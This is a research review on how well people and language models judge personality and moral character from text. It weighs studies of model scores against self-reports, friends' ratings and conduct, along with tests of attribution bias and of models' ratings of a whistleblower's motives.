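*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined ratings of 44,178 people from 263 samples. Raters who saw a person frequently were somewhat more accurate, but accuracy improved substantially only when they had a close relationship. Closeness helped most with traits that are hard to see, such as emotional stability, and very little with agreeableness, which overlaps with moral character. *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices* (Manson, Gervais and Bryant, 2018) summarises earlier research on strangers, which found that extraversion is the easiest of the Big Five traits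 to judge, followed by conscientiousness and agreeableness.

Simine Vazire's *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010) tested who judges each trait best. Vazire had 165 people rate themselves and one another, some as friends and some as strangers, and compared the ratings with behaviour in laboratory tests. People themselves, their friends and strangers were about equally good at judging traits related to extraversion. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which others can't easily see. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intelligence, because most people's wish to be clever distorts their view of themselves.

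Vazire didn't test honesty, but her reasoning suggests that it is hard to judge, since it is as desirable as intelligence and often as hard for strangers to see as anxiety. The most promising judges are therefore people who know the person well.

### Judging honesty and psychopathic traits

The evidence that people can recognise moral character comes mainly from friends and relatives of the person being judged. In the study by Helzer and colleagues, they agreed on how good someone was overall and, to some extent, on which of six moral traits were stronger or weaker in that person. This suggests that they had observed something more specific than general likeability, though they could also have heard the same stories about the person. Strangers have no such observations or stories to draw on.

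Pascual-Ezama, Muñoz and Prelec (2021), in *Do Not Tell Me More; You Are Honest*, tested how accurately people judge strangers making real decisions about money, using clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In the game, two contestants each secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. All the contestants in the clips promised to split, but half then stole. The researchers showed ten contestants to 1,582 online workers, who judged each one before and after hearing them speak.

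| | Before hearing them | After hearing them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest contestants judged honest | 62% | 56% |
| Dishonest contestants judged dishonest | 26% | 42% |
| Average of the two | 44% | 49% |

Overall, the workers were right 47% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. They looked good at recognising honest people only because they called most people honest. Before anyone spoke, about 46% of the contestants they called honest were honest.

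Pascual-Ezama and colleagues attribute the change in the second column to the extra information, but the question had changed too. The workers first said whether each contestant seemed honest in general, and later whether the contestant would keep their promise. With only ten contestants, a few misleading faces could have brought the results below chance. One decision on a game show is also a weak test of character, since a contestant might steal only out of fear that the other would.

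Strangers may have particular trouble judging honesty-humility, the sixth HEXACO trait, because some people who are low in it make an excellent first impression. Klusmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which strangers watched short videos of people introducing themselves. The strangers viewed narcissists especially favourably because of their neat appearance, confident movements and humour. The part of narcissism most closely linked to being liked was a tendency to exploit others and feel entitled to special treatment. These traits are close to the opposite of honesty-humility, so a judge who equated a good impression with good character would tend to rate such people high in honesty-humility when they are low in it.

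Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes lying, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Many psychologists think these traits vary by degree across the whole population. Research on how well people judge psychopathy in prisoners has produced mixed results. Manson and colleagues describe a study in which student judges did better than chance at rating psychopathy in male inmates from clips of five and ten seconds. A study of female inmates that used similar methods found no significant accuracy.

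Manson and colleagues filmed conversations between students who had just met, then showed 90 seconds of each to 108 other students. These judges filled in a psychopathy questionnaire on behalf of the people in the video, and their answers were compared with those the people gave about themselves. On the traits most closely linked to manipulation and callousness, the judgments tracked the self-reports only when the judges could hear what people said. Even then, the relationship was roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.10. At that level, 53% of the people a judge places above the median would really be above it.

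The students' race had a larger effect on the ratings. With the sound on, judges rated White students about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on these traits than other students, although the two groups' self-reports did not differ significantly. When the analysis accounted for race, the weak link between ratings and self-reports was no longer statistically significant. Judges who thought most people trustworthy were also less accurate about the students who reported the most psychopathic traits.

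The true accuracy could be higher than these figures, because manipulative people may not admit to manipulation on a questionnaire. It could also be lower for the most dangerous people, who are rare among university students. Still, 0.10 is far below the 0.39 for thin slices in general, so the larger figure is the wrong benchmark for judgments of who is dangerous.

### The extra weight of bad acts

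People usually give immoral acts more weight than moral ones when they judge someone's character. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston reported this in *Negativity and Extremity Biases in Impression Formation* (1989), a review of experiments in which people read about several acts and rated the person who performed them. The reverse was often true when people judged ability, and one brilliant performance outweighed several mediocre ones.

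Their explanation was that people give weight to whatever best separates one kind of person from another. For immoral acts, this is essentially the Bayesian argument for giving a theft more weight than a day of honest behaviour. For ability, a good performance is more informative than a bad one, because anyone can have a bad day but few people can play a difficult sonata. A general preference for bad news would not easily explain this. People can be right to give bad acts more weight than good ones and still give them too much.

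How easily someone can recover from a bad impression is less clear. In *Caught in the Act* (1992), Skowronski and Carlston found that impressions based on immoral acts were harder for later contradictory acts to overturn than impressions based on moral ones. Memory may contribute to this, because people may find it harder to reconsider a judgement when they have forgotten the acts behind it. Sherman's experiments suggest that people at first judge someone by recalling particular acts but later rely on a stored summary, such as "dishonest", and that extreme acts speed up this change.

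Other experiments have found that people revise their impressions more readily. In *Beliefs About Bad People Are Volatile* (2018), Jenifer Siegel, Molly Crockett and colleagues asked participants to predict the choices of two strangers who could earn money by giving someone else electric shocks. One stranger was much more willing to do so than the other. Participants were less certain about the more harmful stranger and changed their minds about that person faster as they saw new choices. This result may differ from the earlier one because Siegel's participants made a long series of predictions and saw at once whether each was right, feedback that a manager reading a complaint about an employee doesn't get.

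A new explanation of a seemingly bad act can improve a first impression more than a later good deed can. In *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson told participants about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses and took "precious things". Participants disliked him, even on an indirect test meant to detect reactions they might not report. They then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. Their impressions reversed, including on the indirect test. News of an unrelated heroic act had much less effect.

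## Model scores checked against self-reports, observers and conduct

Most tests of language models on real people correlate the model's scores with each person's own answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Agreeableness and conscientiousness are therefore usually the closest these tests come to measuring moral character.

### Scores from Facebook posts

Peters and Matz (2024) ran an early large test in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates, roughly 3,400 words, from each of 1,000 adult Facebook users who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. GPT-4's scores correlated with the self-reports at 0.31 on average, ranging from 0.26 for conscientiousness to 0.33 for openness. GPT-4 did about as well as older systems trained specifically to infer personality, though it was given no worked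 examples.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on two years of posts by 1,214 Italian users, most of them aged 18 to 25. Even when the scores were averaged across both models and both years, their correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion. The abstract gives higher figures, 0.18 to 0.31, because it corrects for the imprecision of the ten-item questionnaire to estimate how well the scores would match a perfectly precise one.

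### A favourable result and a weak one

The most encouraging evidence comes from Wright and colleagues, who found that models' scores based on streams of thought and video diaries closely matched people's self-ratings. They used seven commercial models, and the average of the seven matched best. The University of Michigan suggested in its announcement that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It also explained that the study didn't compare the models with anyone's actual friends or relatives, so the comparison relies on figures from other research. The study had a little over 160 participants, and with a sample of 160, a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true one between 0.26 and 0.52.

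In the study by Zhu and colleagues, model scores from 555 interviews correlated only weakly with self-reports, at no more than 0.27. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on the 518 of those interviews that had complete questionnaires. The model's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.16 for conscientiousness, 0.07 for agreeableness, and slightly below zero for the other three traits.

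Three of the same researchers had already reported correlations between −0.09 and 0.20 for 102 interviews, in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025). The participants were nearly all men of working age and answered much the same questions as the 103 firefighters in the larger collection. The two groups may be the same people, in which case the results are not independent.

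Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, showed 374 people at workplace training sessions a picture full of numbered characters and had them say aloud which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends, and which they liked most and least. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, had models label writers as high or low on each trait. Their largest collection was 2,468 essays by people told to write whatever came to mind.

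| Study and model | People | Text | Openness | Conscien-tiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz, GPT-4 | 1,000 | 200 Facebook posts | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Marengo and colleagues, two models averaged | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5 mini | 518 | Interviews, about 3,000 words | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
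| Yang and Li, GPT-5.4 | 374 | Five spoken answers about a picture | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Harbison and Goel, GPT-5.4 mini | 2,468 | Essays, about 670 words | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

All of these scores are zero-shot. The only figure above 0.33 is for extraversion, which strangers also find easiest to judge.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The results probably differ partly because the tasks prompt people to say different things. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) found in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* that writing prompts designed to bring out a particular trait gave more accurate scores than generic ones, because the answers contained more relevant information. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* describes an experiment in which 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4. The correlations averaged about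 0.45 when the chatbot was instructed to assess the person's personality, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Yang and Li's picture task made people explain where they would fit into a social scene, which may be why it worked so well for extraversion and so poorly for most other traits.

The interviews asked about the previous day and then, in most cases, about stressful experiences and how the person had coped. A firefighter's account of a frightening emergency call may reveal more about the event than about the firefighter's character. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the free-flowing material used by Wright and colleagues may be easier to score.

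That can't be the whole explanation, because Harbison and Goel's essays were free-flowing too. Their correlations are understated because sorting people into "high" and "low" discards information. If the scores follow bell curves and both splits fall at the median, a correlation of r between full scores becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π between labels. Under those assumptions, the essay results correspond to full-score correlations of about 0.18 to 0.34. This is close to what Peters and Matz found for Facebook posts, so free-flowing writing doesn't by itself produce unusually accurate scores.

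A short questionnaire can also make model scores look less accurate than they are, because even perfect scores would correlate with it only at the square root of its reliability. The ten-item questionnaire in the interview study had estimated reliabilities from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, which limits the correlations to about 0.66 and 0.83. Dividing the conscientiousness correlation by its limit raises it only from 0.16 to 0.19, and this correction cannot make a negative correlation positive. Questionnaire length explains more of the difference between the two Facebook studies. The same correction raises the average correlation in the Italian study from 0.17 to 0.25, about halfway to GPT-4's 0.31. The correction may be too large, because very short questionnaires often use two dissimilar questions per trait to cover more of the trait, which makes the answers look less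 reliable than they are.

Adding text helps mainly when the record is very short. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, an earlier version of the interview study, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) cut the transcripts to different lengths. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they reached 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and whole transcripts did no better. Peters and Matz likewise found that most of the benefit of adding posts came well before the 200th. The average interview was nearly as long as the Facebook records that gave much better results, so a shortage of words is unlikely to explain the interview study's weaker results.

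Differences between models seem to have been fairly small. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every trait in the first Facebook study, but no difference was statistically significant. Harbison and Goel found that none of five models from different generations did consistently better than the rest. In Yang and Li's study, GPT-5.4 and a DeepSeek model had almost identical results for extraversion and agreeableness. The interview studies used mainly small models, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which might infer more from the same text.

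Zhu and colleagues' preparation of the interviews could have done more to lower the correlations in the 2025 study. Before scoring, they removed punctuation and very common words. Standard lists of such words include "I" and "not", so "I was not angry" could become "angry". But in the 2026 follow-up, GPT-5 mini received the transcripts in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions, and the correlations were still close to zero.

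The interview participants also rated themselves unusually low on agreeableness and conscientiousness, averaging 2.6 and 2.7 on a five-point scale. People usually describe themselves favourably on these traits, and Yang and Li's participants averaged between 3.5 and 3.6 for both. In the 2025 study, every model's scores for "is outgoing, sociable" correlated negatively with people's own answers, although sociability is normally the easiest quality to detect. The participants came from five separate studies, and a difference in who took part or how one study recorded its answers could have distorted the results. The near-zero figures may therefore understate how well models can infer character from an interview.

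On balance, the unusually good result and the unusually bad one both deserve less weight than the results between them. For ordinary text not written with personality in mind, zero-shot scores mostly correlate with Big Five self-reports at 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations can be higher when the text is collected to reveal a trait, especially extraversion. Wright and colleagues' result suggests that the improvement could extend to other traits, but the study needs repeating with more people.

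### Training a model on people's answers

Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which means they continued its training on examples of text paired with questionnaire scores. They trained it on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the remaining 20%, about 104 people. They did this twice with the same settings.

| Trait | First fine-tuned model | Second fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
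| Conscientiousness | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.09 | −0.14 |

These are by far the highest correlations in this group of studies for the two traits nearest to moral character. But the model may have learned to recognise which of the five original studies a person came from, since firefighters talk about fires, patients talk about illness, and each study had its own questions. Suppose a sample were half firefighters and half patients, with average conscientiousness 1.5 points apart and an overall standard deviation of 1.3, as in the interview data. A system that could only tell the two groups apart would achieve a correlation of 0.58, even though it couldn't tell which of two firefighters was more conscientious.

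Another result fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues also trained a simpler system, which converts each transcript into a list of numbers and fits a statistical formula to them. It did at least as well with fewer training examples, averaging 0.31 across the five traits with 82 examples and 0.27 with 414. A system should need many more examples to learn subtle signs of character than to tell a fire station from a hospital. The researchers suggest instead that this happened because they did not adjust the formula's settings for each sample size. Testing the models separately within each of the five groups would help decide between these explanations.

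Models trained for the task also did better in other comparisons, but by smaller margins. Chawota and colleagues found that zero-shot scores agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned ones most, though every method had some validity. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), systems trained on Reddit posts beat zero-shot GPT-4o. However, the zero-shot instructions described the text as someone's answers to five questions, which may have made GPT-4o less accurate.

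Yang and Li tried a two-stage method. A model first listed the evidence for each trait, noting whether people were describing themselves or only saying what they admired. A trained statistical system then turned the lists into scores. With the DeepSeek model, this raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.26 and the correlation for conscientiousness from 0.04 to 0.29, but slightly lowered the correlation for extraversion. Yang and Li say they can't tell how much of the gain came from sorting the evidence and how much from the training.

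Self-reports are a weak measure of moral traits, and fine-tuning on them makes the problem worse, because a model trained on dishonest people's claims to be honest would learn to rate such people as honest.

### What the scores rest on

A model could score someone as extraverted because of how they write or because they mention playing football. Harbison and Goel developed LEX-EC to investigate the difference without access to a model's internal workings. It has three steps:

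1. A model labels each writer as high or low on each trait from the full text.
2. A program replaces most of the words with underscores. It keeps punctuation, emoji, grammatical words such as "I" and "because", and words on published lists to do with emotion and ways of thinking. Topics, places, activities and numbers disappear.
3. The model labels the masked text, and the researchers compare both sets of labels with the writers' self-reports.

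A sentence such as "I am nervous because my daughter starts at Leeds on Monday" would become something like "I am nervous because my _ at _ on _".

The effect of masking differed by trait and type of text. In the essays, the correlation for agreeableness stayed at about 0.15, while the one for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The researchers also tested 226 students' introductions to an online course, which averaged 89 words. Extraversion was the only trait that models detected with any regularity in these posts, and masking reduced its correlation from 0.23 to 0.06 with one model. The link with extraversion was statistically detectable in seven of ten combinations of model and instructions when the posts were complete, and in two when they were masked.

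The shortest texts were single Facebook posts by 164 people, averaging 17 words. Models will usually judge a stranger from one post if asked, but only four of 50 tests on the full posts found a detectable link with any trait, and two or three would be expected by chance. None of the links the researchers rechecked after masking remained detectable.

A lower correlation after masking is evidence that the hidden words had helped the model, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on stereotypes. Along with "mother of two" and "Leeds", the program hides legitimate evidence of character, such as "volunteered" and "finished early". Masked text is also shorter and stranger than normal writing, which could itself reduce accuracy. If the correlation persists, the remaining words must contain enough information to produce it, although the model may have used different words when it had the full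 text.

A model's explanations of its labels are a poor substitute for this kind of test. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o mini explain its extraversion labels for the student posts, and half the explanations mentioned topics or personal background. When they instructed it to give evidence from language and style, that share fell to 32%, but neither set of instructions produced consistently more accurate labels across models. Under the original instructions, the model mentioned sports and fitness in 14 explanations of correct "high" labels and 14 of incorrect ones.

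### Repeatability across runs, models and years

Marengo and colleagues measured repeatability on the same people by having each model produce every score ten times, comparing the two models' scores, and comparing scores from one year's posts with scores from the next year's.

| Trait | Two runs of GPT-4o | GPT-4o and Gemini | One year and the next | Models and self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
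| Extraversion | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Agreeableness | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first column shows single runs on the most recent year's posts, and the other columns use averages of ten runs. Agreeableness scores were the most repeatable of the five traits but had nearly the lowest agreement with self-reports. Gemini's scores were more repeatable than GPT-4o's, with single-run repeatability of about 0.90 to 0.98, but agreed no better with self-reports.

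Averaging several runs takes little compute and reduces random variation, but it can improve accuracy only slightly when the runs already agree. For conscientiousness, averaging ten runs of GPT-4o raised the repeatability of its scores from 0.70 to 0.96. By the usual formula, this should multiply the correlation with self-reports by √(0.96/0.70), or 1.17, so a correlation of 0.14 would become 0.16.

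The stability from one year to the next could mean that the models had detected a lasting trait, or that people have lasting habits on Facebook. Someone who posts complaints about trains every winter will look irritable every year, whether or not they are irritable elsewhere. The two models could agree because both score such posts in the same way. Marengo and colleagues see the agreement as a sign that both models pick up signals relevant to personality. The self-reports give this some support, since every correlation was above zero, but most of what the models agreed on was not reflected in how people described themselves.

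### Errors that a correlation hides

A correlation does not change if every score is two points too high, but an employer who rejects everyone below 4 would then accept people whose correct score is as low as 2.

In the Facebook study by Marengo and colleagues, the models' conscientiousness scores missed people's own ratings by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for random guesses. Squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, was 5.22 for the models and 6.26 for the random guesses. The models ranked people slightly better than chance, but they were less accurate than giving everyone a 4, which would have produced a squared error of no more than about 3.3. That figure is so much lower than the one for random guesses because guesses spread evenly between 1 and 7 have a variance of at least 3, which adds directly to their squared error.

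Yang and Li found the same problem with GPT-5.4. For every trait except extraversion, its scores had a larger squared error than if it had given everyone the sample average.

Yang and Li also looked at the 38 people who described themselves as least agreeable. These people rated themselves 2.4 on average on a nine-point scale, while GPT-5.4 gave them 6.8. Yang and Li interpret such errors as a tendency to pull extreme scores towards a socially acceptable middle. But most of this error follows from the weak correlation, 0.18, between the model's scores and the self-ratings. At that correlation, a model that made the best use of what it had detected would score nearly everyone close to the overall average of 6.1, and would give these 38 people about 6.0. Better calibration could therefore remove about 0.8 points of the 4.4-point error, and removing the rest would take better information. With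 or without better calibration, a manager who relied on such scores to find disagreeable applicants would miss most of them.

The direction of the error also varies between settings. Models rated Facebook users as less agreeable and less conscientious than the users rated themselves. In the interviews, models rated people too high on these traits, putting nearly 300 too many in the top band. A company that corrected its scores using one kind of text could therefore make them less accurate for another.

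High accuracy on yes-or-no labels can hide a failure to detect a trait. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* tested five models on essays, Facebook posts and Reddit posts. Only 18% of the Reddit posts came from people labelled conscientious, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time without identifying any of them. Giving the models detailed descriptions of each trait led to fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to label a trait as present. No combination of model and instructions was consistently reliable, and GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer.

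A model's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether its estimate is accurate. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (Piastra and Catellani, 2025), the researchers asked GPT-4 to give each estimate a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* reports that the scores were unreliable and that asking for them made the estimates worse. The research news site 360info describes a model that often stated high confidence in estimates based on too little text.

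### Agreement with friends, raters and public opinion

Only a few studies have compared model scores with the opinions of people who know the person. Peters and Matz had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of their 1,000 users. On average, the friends' ratings correlated at 0.28 with GPT-4's scores and at 0.30 with the users' own ratings. This suggests that the model's scores and the friends' ratings reflect some of the same information, but with only 68 people, the true correlation between them could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.49. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* describes a Czech study of 155 people who each wrote four short letters, including a job application and an apology. Their partners predicted their self-reports better than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 often rated people high on a trait but rarely low.

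Models can predict the judgments of people who read the same text far better than they usually predict self-reports. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict direct evaluations of people's written answers, the correlations averaged 0.83. The models can read the same answers the evaluators judged, but they have no access to the years of experience that shape how the writers see themselves.

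The highest correlations for an untrained model come from Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities*. They asked ChatGPT-4 about 226 public figures and compared its answers with the average ratings of 600 people. The correlations ranged from 0.76 for openness to 0.87 for agreeableness. Individual human raters had lower correlations with the average, from 0.56 to 0.66.

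That result shows how well the model predicted public opinion, whether or not that opinion was right, because the instructions asked how far "most people" would agree with statements such as "I see Donald Trump as extraverted, enthusiastic". The model also had no short record to judge, only a name and whatever it had learned about that person in training from news articles, books and online arguments. Its answers were somewhat closer to the human ratings for people whose Wikipedia pages had more visitors, as expected if it drew on such material. It would have no public opinion to reproduce for someone like Dana.

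### Tests against conduct

The evidence is thinnest on whether model scores predict what people do. Wright and colleagues report that their scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, including stress, social behaviour and whether people had received a diagnosis. Chawota and colleagues also found some relationship between scores and outside outcomes. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, a study of a job-interview chatbot, adding zero-shot scores to applicants' own questionnaires somewhat improved predictions of work-related outcomes. These results suggest that the scores capture more than how people describe themselves, but outcomes such as stress are a poor guide to whether someone would steal.

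None of the studies that report results by trait checked model scores against cheating, money returned in a trust game or reoffending. They all measured the Big Five, which doesn't include honesty-humility. Zhu and colleagues recommend that future research compare model scores with behaviour and with reports by people who know the person.

Agreeableness scores are a poor substitute for tests of honest conduct. Suppose a model's scores correlate with agreeableness at 0.2, and agreeableness correlates with some honest act at 0.2. If agreeableness is the only link between the scores and the act, they will correlate at 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Of the people the model scored above the median, 51% would then be above the median in how honestly they acted.

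A direct test would need to be fairly large, because a single act is a weak measure of honesty. If one act correlates with honesty at 0.45, as in the earlier table, model scores that correlate with honesty at 0.3 would correlate with that act at only 0.13. A study would need about 430 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this correlation at the usual level of statistical significance. Averaging each person's results over ten different opportunities to cheat would raise the expected correlation to 0.25 and reduce the number of participants needed to about 120.

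## Whether models allow for situation and motive

Comparing a model's scores with questionnaires can show how often the scores are right, but it reveals little about how the model gets from an act to a judgment of the person. Researchers study that step by giving a model an invented act and changing one detail, such as who did it or whether the person had a grudge. Most of these experiments can show that a model contradicts itself or explains an act differently from how people do, but not that its judgment is wrong, because the person doesn't exist.

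### Tests of correspondence bias

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including correspondence bias. For this bias, the prompt described a controversial action, either as the model's own or as one it had observed someone else take. The model then rated on a seven-point scale whether character or the situation better explained the action. The bias score was highest when a model attributed its own action to the situation and the other person's to character.

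GPT-4o scored 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. The benchmark's usual formula divides the difference between the two answers by the larger one, so answers of 6 and 5 would score 0.17. Both versions contained the same facts, so even this small difference is an inconsistency. But the test compares actors with observers, as Bertram Malle's review did, so a model that attributed behaviour to character in both roles would score zero, as would one that carefully took account of the circumstances in both.

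*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models more directly for "overattribution". In one example, a highly qualified job candidate seems a little irritable and disengaged. The model must choose between asking if something is wrong and concluding that the candidate is a poor fit, and the second answer counts as biased. The share of biased answers ranged from 11% for GPT-4.1 to 70% for two smaller models, with o4-mini at 34% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 46%. Larger models tended to do better, but size explained only 8% of the variation, and models trained to reason step by step had no significant advantage. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

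More detailed prompts made the answers more biased. With the shortest prompts, an average of 33% of answers were biased. This rose to 48% when the prompts broke the task into steps, and was almost as high when they described the qualities of a good answer, even though these prompts often asked for objectivity or fairness. More detail reduced most of the other biases in the study. Knipper and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew the models' attention to the behaviour that encouraged the biased answer.

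The example about the candidate has a preferred answer, but that answer can't be proved correct without figures the example doesn't give. Knipper and colleagues counted answers as biased whether or not they were correct. Suppose 20% of highly qualified candidates are poor fits, and half of those seem irritable at interview. If 15% of the good candidates also seem irritable, perhaps because they slept badly, an irritable candidate has a 45% chance of being a poor fit. If only 5% of the good candidates do, the chance is 71%. Asking is still sensible because it takes a minute and might settle the matter, but a manager could ask while believing that the candidate is probably irritable by nature. The example therefore tests what a model recommends more than what it infers about the person.

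A version of Jones and Harris's essay study would be a better test. Malberg and colleagues mention the design, but neither benchmark used it. A researcher could have a model estimate writers' opinions from essays on both sides of an issue, then divide the gap between the two sides for assigned essays by the gap for freely chosen ones. The ratio would be 0 for a judge who allowed fully for the assignment and 1 for a judge who ignored it. It was 0.50 for the American students in the original study. The test would need new topics, since models' training data probably includes descriptions of the Castro essays.

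### Passing states and lasting traits

An act can also reflect a temporary state, such as panic or exhaustion. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) collected posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user, each from a different forum. Two methods extracted psychological features from every post, and GPT-4o used these to answer questionnaires as the post's author would. Lasting differences between people accounted for 26% to 28% of the variation in scores, and the rest was variation between posts by the same person.

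Harry and colleagues attribute this remainder to context, since people write differently in a forum about depression than in one about personal finance. But the remainder also includes measurement error, probably a lot of it. Scores from the two methods for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. The methods agreed much better, at 0.71, on each post's overall profile across 26 scales, but that could be because nearly everyone scores higher on some scales than on others. If error made up half of the total variation, lasting differences would account for about 54% of the rest.

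Whatever the cause, these figures imply that scores from two posts by the same person correlate at only about 0.27, so one post is a poor guide to how its author would score elsewhere. Hartshorne and May found a similar correlation between two different honesty tests.

Harry and colleagues also gave three models descriptions of six types of user and asked them questions involving values. The replies hardly changed with the description, and the researchers call the models "state-blind". The study tested how models reply to a user rather than how they judge someone's character. Replies that are the same for every user don't reflect lasting traits either, so the result doesn't show that models mistake a temporary state for a trait. A researcher could test that by having a model judge the same act with and without evidence of a temporary state, such as a note that the person had been awake all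 night.

### How five models judged a whistleblower

Two studies of one story provide more detailed evidence about motives. Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues tested the story on two groups of people, of 125 and 742, and Wu and Dreher (2026) later used it in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In the story, a physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and does one of four things: keeps quiet, tells the hospital's compliance office, tells the authorities or goes to a national newspaper.

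Readers rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits, including honesty and trustworthiness, and on 12 statements about motives. The motives fell into four groups: duty, wanting to help others, self-interest, and hostility, which meant wanting to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad. Five models answered the same questions 200 times for each version of the story, in the role of people similar to the human readers in age, gender and student status.

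The models ranked the four versions of Dr Bauer's character much as people did. Their ratings had correlations of 0.90 or higher with those of the smaller human group and between 0.75 and 0.94 with those of the larger one. But each correlation compares only four averages, so it can be high even when a model misses something important. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 with the smaller group, although it rated the silent physician almost exactly the same as the one who went to the newspaper.

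The models' ratings differed more from people's on why Dr Bauer acted. On average, the models rated the wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and duty 0.70 points higher, while rating hostility 1.07 points lower and self-interest 0.91 points lower. The gap in hostility was widest when Dr Bauer went to the newspaper. The human ratings in this table come from the smaller group.

| | Character if silent | Character if told newspaper | Wish to help if told newspaper | Hostility if told newspaper |
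|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.70 | 3.38 | 2.80 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.46 | 4.36 | 4.79 | 1.32 |
| GPT-4o | 2.53 | 4.51 | 4.79 | 1.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.95 | 3.71 | 5.12 | 2.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.09 | 4.08 | 3.04 | 2.63 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.19 | 4.55 | 5.16 | 1.67 |

On average, people rated a physician who reported fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 points). This may be because someone who keeps quiet can be trying to protect a colleague. Every model rated the physician who reported the fraud as keener, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

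Perceived hostility was also less strongly related to judgments of character in the models than in people. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility was associated with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, after controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. The link was weaker in four of the five models and absent in some. This finding is less certain than the difference in average ratings, because the models' ratings varied less than people's, which can distort estimates of how ratings are related.

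GPT-4o, Gemini and gpt-oss-120b rated the silent physician's character lower than people did, but rated the physician who reported the fraud higher. Reporting raised the character rating by an average of 1.2 points among people and by 2.2 to 2.6 points among these three models. DeepSeek and Llama rated the silent physician higher than people did.

### What a model computes before it answers

A low rating for hostility could mean that the model doesn't detect hostility in the story. It could also mean that the model detects it but gives a lower rating, perhaps because its training discouraged it from accusing people of malice. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these explanations in Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model whose internal calculations anyone can inspect. Their method had four steps:

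1. They wrote short texts about 70 everyday events, such as telling a landlord or a coach about something. Each text had four versions, which differed only in the motive they stated.
2. They gave the model each text with a statement to rate, such as "wanted to harm others", and recorded the long list of numbers the model had computed just before answering.
3. For each motive, they fitted a formula called a linear probe, which multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. They chose weights that gave high totals to texts stating the motive and low totals to the others.
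4. They applied the probes to the story about Dr Bauer and compared the results with the ratings the model was about to give.

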